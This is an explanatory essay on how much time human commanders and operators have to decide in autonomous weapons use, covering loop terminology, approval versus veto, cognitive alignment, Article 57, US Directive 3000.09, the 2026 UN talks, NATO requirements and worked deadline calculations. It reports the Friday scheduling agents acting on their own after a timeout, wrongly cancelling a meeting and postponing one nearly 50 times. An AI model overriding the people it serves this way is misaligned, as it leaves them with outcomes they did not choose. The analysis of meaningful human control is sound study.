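# When people must decide in the use of autonomous weapons: decision deadlines and cognitive alignment between operator and machine

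## Who decides what, and when, in the use of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets by itself after a person has switched it on or launched it. The US Department of Defense has used much the same definition since 2012, as *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly for narrow tasks. Some ships carry guns that track and shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for a gunner, and some tanks carry protection systems that do the same to rockets. A loitering munition, roughly a cross between a drone and a missile, circles over an area until its sensors detect something that matches a stored description of a target, then dives on it.

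A person still chooses to use an autonomous weapon and sets its limits, and with many systems someone can watch it work and stop it. But each of these decisions has a deadline after which it is no longer useful, and some deadlines come within seconds. So it matters what people have to decide and by when, how long they need to decide well, and whether they understand what the machine is doing.

The *commander* decides whether, where, when and under what limits to use a weapon. The *operator* activates, supervises or stops it. In a small unit, one person can be both.

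### From the plan to the impact

Suppose a brigade wants to send a loitering munition against armoured vehicles on a road behind the front. The commander decides first, during mission planning, when there is usually more time than there will be later. The commander must judge whether the weapon suits this road, then set its target profile (the sensor readings that will count as a target), the area it may search and how long it may stay there. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) add to these settings a list of places the weapon must not strike and fail-safe rules that make it return or destroy itself if it leaves its area or malfunctions.

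The next decision is the *activation decision*, to switch on or launch a weapon that may then select targets without further approval. At this point neither commander nor operator knows which vehicle the munition will hit, or exactly when and where. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the core problem with autonomous weapons is that the surroundings trigger the attack and the user does not choose the particular target. The delay between activation and the use of force can range from hours to months, depending on the weapon. For this munition it might be forty minutes, long enough for a column of refugees to turn onto the road.

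While the munition searches, the operator has no target to judge but can judge whether the plan still holds. If there is a working radio link and the design allows it, the operator can shrink the search area or call off the attack.

Events move faster once the sensor data match the target profile. The operator now faces an *in-attack decision*, which is whether to approve, change or stop an attack after activation and before its effect. This means judging whether the object on the screen is a tank or a tractor, and who is standing next to it. A munition without a link, or one with no provision for human input at this stage, continues without this decision. Next the munition dives. Some designs allow an abort during the dive, but a shell cannot be recalled once fired. Even where an abort is possible, there is a latency between a user's decision and the weapon's execution of it, which Boulanin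 and colleagues put at anything from milliseconds to minutes. After impact, the only decisions left concern the next attack.

Writing from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time a person can approve or veto a specific strike, algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave very little to choose between. They therefore think it is a mistake to treat the moment just before firing as the one that counts, and they want a commander's intent built into the software beforehand. Boulanin and colleagues also care about early decisions, but they insist that early human involvement cannot substitute for control at the point of use, where people can judge the specific attack.

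### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion classifies weapons by the human's place in a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person acts. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires while an operator supervises and can override it. With a human *out of* the loop, it selects targets and fires without any human input. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) states that keeping a human in the loop suits separate actions with long periods between decisions, such as planning a trajectory, because the person then has time to evaluate the machine's recommendations.

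Sources define "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently, so anyone comparing two documents has to check what the terms mean in each. In the aerospace paper, a machine that waits for human approval has a human in the loop. Boulanin and colleagues reserve "in the loop" for direct remote control and list authorising an attack among the powers of a human on the loop. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopaedia entry, equates on-the-loop weapons with "semi-autonomous" ones, while Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) equates them with what the US directive calls a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

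Even better definitions would not clearly separate weapons with a human on the loop from those with a human out of it. *Warfare* describes the difference as one of degree, citing the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome. Both may allow for human control, but no human can monitor and react nearly as fast as the machine. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is nominally on the loop but the supervision is too limited to matter. By that test, whether a weapon counts as fully autonomous depends on the situation as much as on the hardware. An officer may have a fair chance of stopping a ship's gun from firing at a slow drone, but no chance of stopping the same gun from firing at a fast missile.

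Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" is misleading because it has two meanings. In early work on remotely operated machines, the loop was a real circuit in which information flowed from the sensors to a person and instructions flowed back to the motors. In everyday speech, a colleague who keeps you "in the loop" tells you what is going on, and you normally need do nothing. The phrase can therefore make a person who only receives information seem to have control. Wilson and colleagues write mostly about civilian decision systems, where they find no path for instructions to return to the machine. A supervised munition with a radio link does have such a path, so this part of their argument applies to it only partly. They also recommend finding out what the person can see, when the person can intervene, and whether intervening changes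 anything, which is fully applicable to these weapons.

Other critics doubt that the human can do the job even with a real return path. Maoz (2026), in *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War is an Illusion*, argues that people do not really understand how the AI they supervise works internally. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*, on the war in Ukraine, warns that there are more targets than any operator can review.

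### Approval, veto and the clock

A useful way to classify human control is by what happens if the person does nothing. The weapon does not fire under *approval*, which requires a person to say yes, but it does fire under *veto*, where a person must say no in time to stop it.

The distinction goes back to a scale of automation from a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten levels, from full human control to a computer that acts alone and ignores the human. The scale is widely quoted in a wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, which MITRE, a US research organisation, reproduces in a paper on aviation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto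 before automatic execution". If the operator does not respond, the computer therefore does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6 once the time runs out.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls Sheridan and Verplank's scale "mind-limiting", because a single line from human to computer implies that more automation must mean less human control. Parasuraman and colleagues had already split the job into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. This split suits weapons such as the Samsung SGR-1, a South Korean sentry gun whose targeting is autonomous but whose triggering is not, according to Firlej and Taeihagh. Sheridan and Verplank shouldn't be blamed for every use of their scale, though, because according to a chapter in O'Reilly's online library, they wanted to counter the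 popular idea that a system was either automated or not, and never meant the scale to guide designers.

Approval is the stronger safeguard on paper, but an operator can approve a strike without assessing it. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which observed that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little if any judgement. Boulanin and colleagues argue that if the human merely rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, a weapon that requires approval is an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. One reason for rubber-stamping is lack of time, and discussing it requires three definitions.

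The *decision deadline* is the last moment at which a human decision can still change what the weapon does. The *decision window* is the time from when a person has something to decide on until that deadline. The *time required* is the time a trained person needs to perceive, understand, decide and act in the given situation. It varies between people, and for the same person it varies with conditions such as the time of day and how many alarms they have already handled.

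In an example with invented numbers, the munition over the road matches a vehicle to its target profile and will hit it 20 seconds later. The picture takes 2 seconds to reach the operator's screen, an abort command takes 1 second to get back, and the munition needs 3 seconds to pull out of its dive. The deadline is therefore 20 − 3 − 1 = 16 seconds after the match. Because the operator's window opens only when the picture appears, it lasts 14 seconds. An operator who takes 10 seconds to conclude that the vehicle is a tractor can stop the attack, but one who takes 18 seconds to reach the same conclusion is too late.

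The central condition follows directly. A human decision can count only if the time required fits inside the decision window:

time required ≤ decision window

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI in software security, expresses the same idea as a ratio between the decision window and the time a competent person needs for review. When the window is shorter, a person cannot approve each action, so the choice is between automating the action without approval and not automating it. The idea also appears in weapons policy, where ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks the US Congress to set a minimum decision window by statute.

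The consequences of a missed deadline depend on whether the operator can veto a strike or must approve it. With a veto, if the operator in the example responds too late, the munition strikes a tractor. If approval is required and comes too late, the munition does not strike, and a vehicle that was in fact a tank may drive away. That loss is usually tolerable. It is much less tolerable when the weapon is a ship's last defence against an incoming missile, which is why navies are reluctant to require approval for such weapons.

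### Being in time and being right

A decision made by the deadline can still be a bad one. According to Boardman and Butcher's work for a NATO group, summarised in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a person needs five things for meaningful control of a military AI system: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to engage with it and alter its behaviour, an adequate understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do and how the environment will affect it.

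The standard term for grasping the situation is *situation awareness*. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) describes the engineer Mica Endsley's three levels of it, each dependent on the one below. At level 1, perception, the operator sees, for example, a tracked vehicle and two people. At level 2, comprehension, the operator understands that the people are mechanics and the vehicle has broken down. At level 3, projection, the operator foresees that a tow truck with a civilian driver will be beside it by the time the munition arrives. An operator who perceives the scene perfectly can still approve a strike they would have rejected had they foreseen the tow truck.

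An operator can also be right about what is on the road but wrong about what the weapon is doing. The operator may think the munition is still searching when it has already selected a vehicle, or that it will wait for approval when somebody has set it to attack unless the operator vetoes. Such cases lack *cognitive alignment*, which here means the fit between what the operator believes about the situation, the task and the machine's next action, and what the machine is computing and about to do.

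This use of "cognitive alignment" is not settled. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term for AI systems that reason similarly to their users and communicate their reasoning faithfully. Their definition is stricter in one respect, because an operator can predict a machine very well even if it does not reason like a person. Military writers use other terms for related ideas. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare* uses "synchronized cognition" and calls for alignment among command intent, institutional understanding, computation and a changing environment. Researchers on human teams use "shared mental models" for similar long-term understandings of the task and of one another.

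Cognitive alignment differs from both trust and transparency. Trust is an attitude that affects whether people comply with a machine's proposals or rely on its actions. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) warns that trust becomes dangerous when it does not match the machine's reliability. An operator can trust a munition completely while holding a false belief about what it will do next. Transparency is how much the machine and its display show about how the machine works. Even if a display clearly shows the selected target, an operator who is looking at another screen may not know which target the machine has selected.

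In writing about AI, "alignment" most commonly refers to values. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes the value alignment problem as how to keep the activities and goals of autonomous systems in line with human values. An operator can still be surprised by a munition that pursues precisely the goal its commander gave it, and may know exactly what a machine is about to do even when the goal behind it is bad.

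Even with perfect cognitive alignment, the operator and the machine can both be wrong, because alignment compares them with each other and not with the world. Nancy Cooke, who studies how teams share knowledge, noted of human teams that "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong". Researchers on shared mental models therefore measure accuracy as well as similarity. Suppose the munition's software classifies a bus as a troop carrier, and the operator, who sees the same blurred image with that label on it, agrees. The operator knows what the munition has selected and what it will do next, and has ten seconds to spare. The result is still a *mistaken engagement*, an attack on a person or object that the commander did not intend to attack.

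## What laws, directives and system requirements say about time

The main rules in force do not set a number of seconds for either side of that condition. They include duties to call off a bad attack and limits on how long a weapon may run. Both differ from time for a person to decide, but the three are easy to confuse because people discuss all of them as "human control".

### The duty to call off an attack

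Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is the rule with the most legal force. It obliges armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify beforehand that the target is military. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

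The article sets no time limit, but obeying it requires a decision window that is still open. Before impact, someone must learn that something is wrong, understand what it means, and have both a way to stop the attack and enough time to use it. The operator who has 14 seconds to recognise a tractor can carry out this duty, but an operator whose munition has no radio link cannot. Failing to recall a shell in flight does not breach this part of the article.

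Article 57's sentence on cancelling attacks leaves open whether an army must make sure that there is a window for doing so. A neighbouring sentence requires planners to take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack. If a commander could send a munition either with or without a link over a road that refugees might use, sending one without a link would be hard to defend. But "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so the choice would be easier to defend if enemy jamming would cut the link anyway. On this reading, Article 57 pushes armies towards longer windows without requiring any particular length.

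According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, Norway's delegate at UN talks in Geneva in early September 2026 objected to a draft sentence that seemed to treat a determination made before activation as sufficient in every case. The delegate said that constant care requires reassessment as circumstances change. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander can be very careful and still be unable to change what the weapon does next.

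The protocol binds only states that have joined it, and the United States, Israel and Türkiye have not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that customary law puts a similar duty on everyone. The ICRC's wording is slightly weaker than the treaty's, requiring each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive binds the department and its weapons programmes, and is more specific about time than the treaty. It describes autonomous weapons as those that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and requires their designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

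The passage on time is among the requirements for testing. A weapon must complete engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The timeframe requirement was already in the 2012 version, and the 2023 version added the area.

This requirement does constrain the weapon. If a commander gives the loitering munition forty minutes over the road, at minute forty-one it must give up or ask the operator for approval, and it cannot attack if the operator stays silent. But the time limit covers only how long the weapon can operate, not how long the operator has to decide. Within its forty minutes, the munition could match a vehicle and hit it with a decision window of 14 seconds, 2 seconds or none, and still meet the requirement. Nor does the directive set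 how long the operator should have to think about a request at minute forty-one.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The US delegation told the UN expert group in 2018 that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context. The directive also calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These features help cognitive alignment, but the directive again gives no figure for how quickly an operator should be able to work out what the weapon is doing.

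The directive deals with attacks too fast for people most openly in an exemption. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend crewed bases and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt if an operator supervises them and they target materiel and not people. Here a short decision window counts as a reason to let the machine act. For years, nobody knew how strictly the officials would interpret "appropriate" for other weapons, because they had no cases to review. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) reported in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study from the US research organisation CNA, that no weapon needing the review had yet been submitted.

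### What states agreed at the UN in 2026

The UN texts have less force than the directive, but many more governments support them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. In September 2026, its 128 member states agreed on a non-binding document about autonomous weapons (Reuters, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). The document is the final report of the treaty's expert group, and the UN's disarmament office lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The official date is 4 September, although the talks ran into the next morning after the chair proposed to stop the clock.

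The GGE on LAWS had discussed timing for years. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked states which features of a situation should determine the "amount and timing" of human judgment and control. States could agree mostly on how long the weapon runs. The group's 2023 report, covered in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, already called for limits on the duration and scope of operations. The group's working draft of December 2025, *Rolling text*, provided for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

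The chair had suggested a text without the last of these, the limit on the number of attacks, on the view that "scale of operation" covered it. In the September session, Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back. A limit on duration alone doesn't control how many attacks happen in that time. A drone that carries six missiles and may operate for an hour might attack once or six times. If it may make only two attacks before a person has to authorise more, the person comes back into the process after the second attack, however quickly the targets turn up. Norway's delegate called the limit on attacks a very practical way of keeping the results in line with what the commander intended.

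None of these draft limits included a number. The ICRC's delegate, defending them as a bare minimum, pointed out in the United Nations transcript that they set no maximum area or time. Some were weaker still, requiring only that the user be able to limit the weapon, not that the user do so.

A proposal from Ireland came closest to setting a decision window. It would have had people retain the ability to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate thought this impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that the phrase meant a person must be able to apply a judgment to the weapon whenever the law requires one, not that they must have constant control. This reading is sensible, but it doesn't solve Singapore's problem, because a person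 who must make a new judgment three seconds before impact can't apply it in time.

States disagreed over word order. Israel's delegate preferred "control and human judgment" to "human judgment and control", worried that the second phrase, taken as one concept, suggests ongoing control while the weapon operates. Pakistan's delegate replied that Israel's order leaves "control" without the word "human" before it, as if a machine could control itself.

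The second order was adopted. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* reports the chair's explanation to delegates the following week that the adopted elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. The elements also specify how people exercise that control and judgment and set out measures for doing so. They require that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

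According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes, and references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed from the text before its adoption. The organisation does not list limits on duration among the losses. In a United Nations transcript of 3 September, the day before adoption, the chair described part of the paragraph on control measures as essentially in line with the 2023 report. The removal of predictability still matters for timing, because the less predictable a weapon is, the sooner a commander's judgment at launch goes out of date, and the more depends on somebody being able to step in later.

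Some states sought to limit how the remaining references to control and human judgment would be interpreted. According to the United Nations transcript of the last session before adoption, Türkiye said that these references create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The following week, Russia's delegate said that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves.

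In November 2026 the treaty's Review Conference gave the experts two more years. Anews reported that they are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or have some other legal status. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which draws on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. A binding international rule on how long a person must have to decide therefore looks unlikely before the end of 2028, and the experts may never write one.

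### Restricting the targets instead of the seconds

The ICRC wants a binding treaty, and regretted in November that the conference had not ordered negotiations on one, but it has not asked for a minimum decision time. It holds that the law requires people to control the *effects* of a weapon in the circumstances of a specific attack, which does not always mean controlling the weapon directly. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the detailed measures on human judgment and control and asked for two additions that bear indirectly on time.

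One proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other things become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and they can stop being lawful targets again. The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again before the strike. A commander who approves the bus as a target may be wrong twenty minutes later. A tank would still be a military objective, so a judgment made at launch stays valid for longer and there is less need for someone to correct the weapon in the last seconds.

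The restriction works for identifying the object but does much less to establish who is next to it. The tow truck with the civilian driver can still pull up beside the tank, and whether the attack remains lawful then depends on a judgment about expected harm that nobody could have made at launch. The restriction therefore makes late decisions rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

The other addition would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, and it mentions wounded, sick and surrendering combatants as well as civilians. Timing adds to the risk because a soldier who was a lawful target when the sensor made its match can surrender before the munition arrives, which leaves the operator even less time to react than the bus does. The ban would prevent this situation,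 so no operator would have to react to it.

### From policy to a requirement that a weapon can fail

Engineers and testers still need "appropriate levels of human judgment" turned into requirements they can build to and test against, and NATO researchers have tried to do this. According to Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, an exploratory team first set out six dimensions of human control, and a later research group, HFM-330, built on them. Five of the six, including time, also appear in the National Academies' summary of the same work. The sixth is an understanding of the system's state, including the quality of its information and the reasons for its recommendations. The team treated all six as matters of degree, so a weapon can allow a little time or a lot.

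HFM-330 then drafted model requirements that a weapons project could copy into its specification. The requirement on time is that the system provide "[sufficient time]" for appropriately trained people to understand the situation, understand the system's state, predict its behaviour, decide whether and how to intervene, and carry out the decision. This is almost the condition from the first section, *time required ≤ decision window*, written as a contract clause. The time has to cover understanding the machine as well as the scene, which makes the requirement more demanding than it looks. If the window is 14 seconds, an operator who needs ten seconds to identify the tractor and another six to find out whether the munition is waiting for approval or will attack without it will decide too late.

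The square brackets mark a value that each project has to fill in. The project should do its own analysis, set a measurable criterion and write a test for it. Boardman and McNeish expect that many of these tests would have users work with the system in live or simulated conditions. They define a requirement as an unambiguous statement that can be tested or measured. "Sufficient time" doesn't meet that definition until the project replaces it with a number, so the project's staff have to do the hardest part of the work.

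The dimensions also affect each other, which is one reason the number is hard to copy from one weapon to the next. The operator needs less time if the display shows the system's state more clearly, and more time if there is a second munition to supervise. A project that gives the operator too little time could therefore improve the display instead of slowing the weapon, and might get the same result.

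Boardman and McNeish do not expect a person to supervise everything in real time. An enemy may block communications, the weapon may have to respond too quickly for a person to supervise it, as in close defence against missiles, or one person may have too many systems to watch. In those cases control has to come earlier, through limits on time, place and behaviour. Another model requirement, which fits these cases, calls for information about the likely situation while the system acts without supervision. For the munition over the road, the commander would need some idea before launch of where the refugees were heading.

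Stumborg and colleagues at CNA collected 565 "risk elements" from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, wrote each one as a question and sorted them into 13 categories. Weapons buyers can turn a question into a "shall" statement in a contract, and commanders can use the same questions as a checklist before an operation. Stumborg and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to make such safeguards a mandatory performance requirement, so that ethical principles would become measurable, testable obligations.

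Time comes up in several categories. The questions on mission duration and geographic extent are meant to ensure that a mission does not run so long that its risk assessment no longer holds, which is the problem of the forty minutes again. Another category covers keeping a human legally accountable without gaps during fast operations, and a third covers adjusting the degree of autonomy as conditions change. No category covers how long a person has to decide. This is a bit surprising in a list of this size, but it matches the law and the UN texts, which limit how long the weapon runs.

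### How many seconds, for whom, measured how

There is good reason not to specify a minimum decision time, because no single number would suit every weapon. Ten seconds of human deliberation might be longer than the whole engagement for a ship under missile attack, but too short for the operator of a munition over a road with civilian traffic to notice the tow truck. Boardman and McNeish note that systems vary in their purpose, surroundings, threats and time pressure, among other things, and conclude that no one approach to human involvement fits all applications. Even the ICRC, which wants the measures on control to be obligatory, accepts that their details will differ from case to case. A legal minimum could also backfire by giving designers little reason to provide more time than it requires.

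But this is only a reason not to set one number for all weapons. It doesn't explain why a project with a known weapon and task should be free to leave the brackets empty. Without a written figure, nobody can distinguish real control from what delegates at the UN talks call "nominal human control", where a person is formally in charge but has too little time, understanding or ability to affect the outcome.

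A requirement that set a number of seconds would also have to say when the count starts. In the example of the munition and the tractor, the deadline comes 16 seconds after the sensor makes its match, but only 14 seconds after the picture reaches the operator. A manufacturer that counts from the match can advertise two more seconds than the operator has to decide.

The NATO wording refers to appropriately trained people, but trained people decide at different speeds. Suppose twenty of them try the tractor scenario in a simulator. Eighteen recognise the tractor and abort within 12 seconds, and the other two need 18. The average is within the 14-second window, but one operator in ten still hits the tractor. Whether 14 seconds is "sufficient time" depends on whether the requirement covers the average operator or nearly all of them, and on how tired they were when they took the test.

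The test also has to check whether the operators were right. If the weapon needs approval, an operator who says yes to everything can respond in about a second. That operator would score best of the twenty if the requirement measured only speed.

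## Calculating the deadline, and when a machine should ask, wait or act

Replacing "[sufficient time]" with a number requires knowing how long operators need and how long they have. Only tests with people can establish how long they need. Before anyone builds the weapon, engineers can work out how much time operators will have, mostly by arithmetic with speeds and distances.

### Working back from the effect

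The decision deadline is the last moment at which the weapon's effect would still be useful, minus the time between the human decision and that effect. That time usually covers the weapon's flight, the launcher's reaction and the delay on the link that carries the order. The decision window opens only when the machine has something to show the operator.

deadline = last useful moment − flight time − launch time − communication delay

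window = deadline − moment the target appears on the operator's screen

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away, and the ship must stop it before it comes within 5 km. All the numbers in this example are invented. The interceptor flies at 900 m/s, so it needs 5.6 seconds to travel 5 km. The launcher takes 5 seconds to react, and the machine takes 15 seconds after detection to identify the missile. The operator is on board, so the communication delay is close to zero. The table compares a missile slightly slower than sound with one at about three times the speed of sound.

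| Seconds after detection | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile reaches the 5 km mark | 66.7 | 20.0 |
| Decision deadline (10.6 s earlier) | 56.1 | 9.4 |
| Machine identifies the missile | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| **Decision window** | **41.1** | **−5.6** |

The operator has about 41 seconds to decide about the slow missile. For the fast one, the window is about minus 6 seconds because the deadline passes before the machine has identified anything. Any human decision about the fast missile therefore has to come before the attack starts.

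If the operator needs 12 seconds per missile, 41 seconds is enough to decide on three that arrive together, but the decision on a fourth would come 7 seconds late. For a single missile, the operator has the full 12 seconds only if it flies slower than about 530 m/s, and has no time to decide if it flies faster than about 780 m/s.

Better hardware would not easily give the operator enough time against the fast missile. Even an interceptor that arrived instantly would only raise the decision window to zero. Cutting identification from 15 seconds to 5 would open a window of about 4 seconds, a third of the 12 the operator needs. To provide all 12, the radar would have to detect the missile at about 43 km, but the curve of the Earth may hide a missile that skims the waves until it is much closer.

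Real systems also leave operators little time. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) describes the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which the writers' laboratory at Johns Hopkins University helped to develop. It puts the horizon for a sea-skimming missile at about 10 nautical miles. A missile that covers half a nautical mile per second hits the ship 20 seconds after it appears. A manual decision typically takes 15 seconds, which leaves the missile 2.5 nautical miles away and the crew 5 seconds for everything else. Prengaman and colleagues conclude that a person cannot be in the loop in this case. A Navy training text, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, gives less than a minute between detecting and engaging an anti-ship missile, for a range of missiles that includes subsonic ones.

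These calculations assume that one shot is enough, which it often isn't. If each engagement succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of stopping a missile within *M* engagements is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*. At *p* = 0.8, allowing three engagements instead of one raises that chance from 80% to 99.2%. Prengaman and colleagues find that a ship typically needs to be able to engage each missile three times, because it has to stop every missile in a raid.

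Leaving time for a second shot makes the deadline for the first one earlier. Suppose the ship in the example must be able to fire once at the slow missile, take 4 seconds to see whether it missed, and fire a second interceptor if it did. The order for the first shot must then come within about 37 seconds of detection. The window shrinks from 41 seconds to 22, so an operator who had time for three missiles now has time for one. If a manufacturer advertises the 41-second window, that figure leaves no time for a second shot.

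The calculation is different for a slow loitering munition, because the deadline is the last moment to abort. In the tractor example, the operator had 14 seconds to veto the strike. Suppose instead that the munition circles until the operator approves. The vehicle drives at 10 m/s and has 3 km of road left inside the search area, so it leaves the area after 300 seconds. Allowing 20 seconds for the dive, 1 second for the order and 2 seconds for the picture, the operator has 277 seconds to approve, and can still abort during most of the dive. Because the munition can wait, the window is about twenty times longer with the same munition and vehicle.

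### Decision points on a map

Military staffs do the same calculation for commanders, usually in minutes or hours. Their main tool is the decision support template, a map overlay that the staff normally develops while war-gaming a plan. According to Marine Corps University's *5-29 Decision Spt Tools*, the template shows decision points, lines that mark the expected movement of both sides over time, "named areas of interest" where the staff will look for signs of what the enemy is doing, and "target areas of interest" where its own forces may strike. An accompanying matrix lists where and when the commander must make a decision for a particular action to take place.

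A decision point is typically a place on the enemy's route. If a decision takes two hours to carry out, the commander has to make it while the enemy is at least two hours from where the action will happen. If the loitering munition takes 20 minutes to prepare and fly to the road, and the armoured column moves at 12 km/h, the decision point is 4 km up the road from the target area.

Information also has a deadline, which planners call the "latest time information is of value". If the commander wants 15 minutes to consider a report, it must arrive while the column is still 7 km away. If the staff needs another 5 minutes to turn a drone's pictures into a report, the drone must spot the column at 8 km. From the Green Notebook's *Making Good Decisions on Time* (2022) recommends finding such times by war-gaming a plan until it fails, so that the staff can work out which signs would warn of the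 failure and when the commander needs to know about them. According to the article, the plan becomes rigid without this step.

A decision point defined by a place instead of a clock time is still right if the column sets off an hour late. But if the column moves at 18 km/h instead of 12, it covers the last 4 km in 13 minutes instead of 20, and the munition arrives 7 minutes too late. A careful staff therefore sets the point using the fastest plausible speed. It can also put a decision point on the road the refugees are taking, so that somebody decides whether to recall the munition before the refugees reach the junction.

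### Asking, waiting and taking the decision back

Once the length of the window is known, the next question is whether the machine should ask the operator and wait, act at once, or ask and then act if no answer comes. A well-developed mathematical treatment of this choice comes from software that rescheduled office meetings.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a system that ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California used heavily for seven months. Each had a software assistant called Friday, which told colleagues whether its user would be on time for a meeting. The first version learned from its user's choices when to ask the user and when to act on its own. If it asked and got no answer, it waited indefinitely while the colleagues sat in the meeting room.

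The researchers then added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday acted by itself. This helped until one Friday agent reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. A weapon under veto works in the same way as the version with the time limit. When the time is up, the weapon carries out its own choice, even if that choice is poor.

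Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a planned sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the agent (the software). D is a step that changes the arrangements to gain time, such as moving the meeting back by 15 minutes. In the strategy HDA, the agent therefore asks the human first, then postpones the meeting, and finally decides for itself.

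They compare strategies by expected utility, the average value of the result:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

Here P(t) is the probability density of an answer arriving at time *t*, EQ(t) is the expected quality of the decision if it comes then, and W(t) is the loss from having waited that long. For each possible arrival time, the formula subtracts the loss from the expected quality, weights the result by how likely an answer is at that time, and adds up the results. The software should eventually take the decision back if the expected loss from waiting any longer comes to exceed the benefit of getting the person's decision instead of its own.

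A D step is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from waiting by more than the loss it causes itself. Scerri and colleagues found that it helps most when the person is moderately likely to answer. If the person is about to answer anyway, the extra time makes little difference, and if they are unlikely ever to answer, it is wasted. For a loitering munition, circling over the road again is a D step that uses fuel and may lose the target. A ship facing an incoming missile has no such option because it can't delay the missile's arrival.

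### A worked case

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator judges 95% of targets correctly and the machine judges 80% correctly. The operator takes 10 seconds to answer on average, and the chance of an answer arriving in the next second is always about one in ten, however long the machine has already waited. A correct decision scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each second of delay subtracts 0.01.

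Waiting one more second gives a 0.1 chance of replacing the machine's decision with the operator's better one. The expected gain is 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.015, which is more than the 0.01 lost by waiting, so the machine should wait. If the machine is right 90% of the time instead of 80%, waiting gains only 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.90) = 0.005 per second, so the machine should act at once.

Waiting for the operator is worth 0.95 minus an average loss of 0.10 from delay, or 0.85. The machine should therefore wait if it is right less than 85% of the time, so it should wait at 80% and act at 90%.

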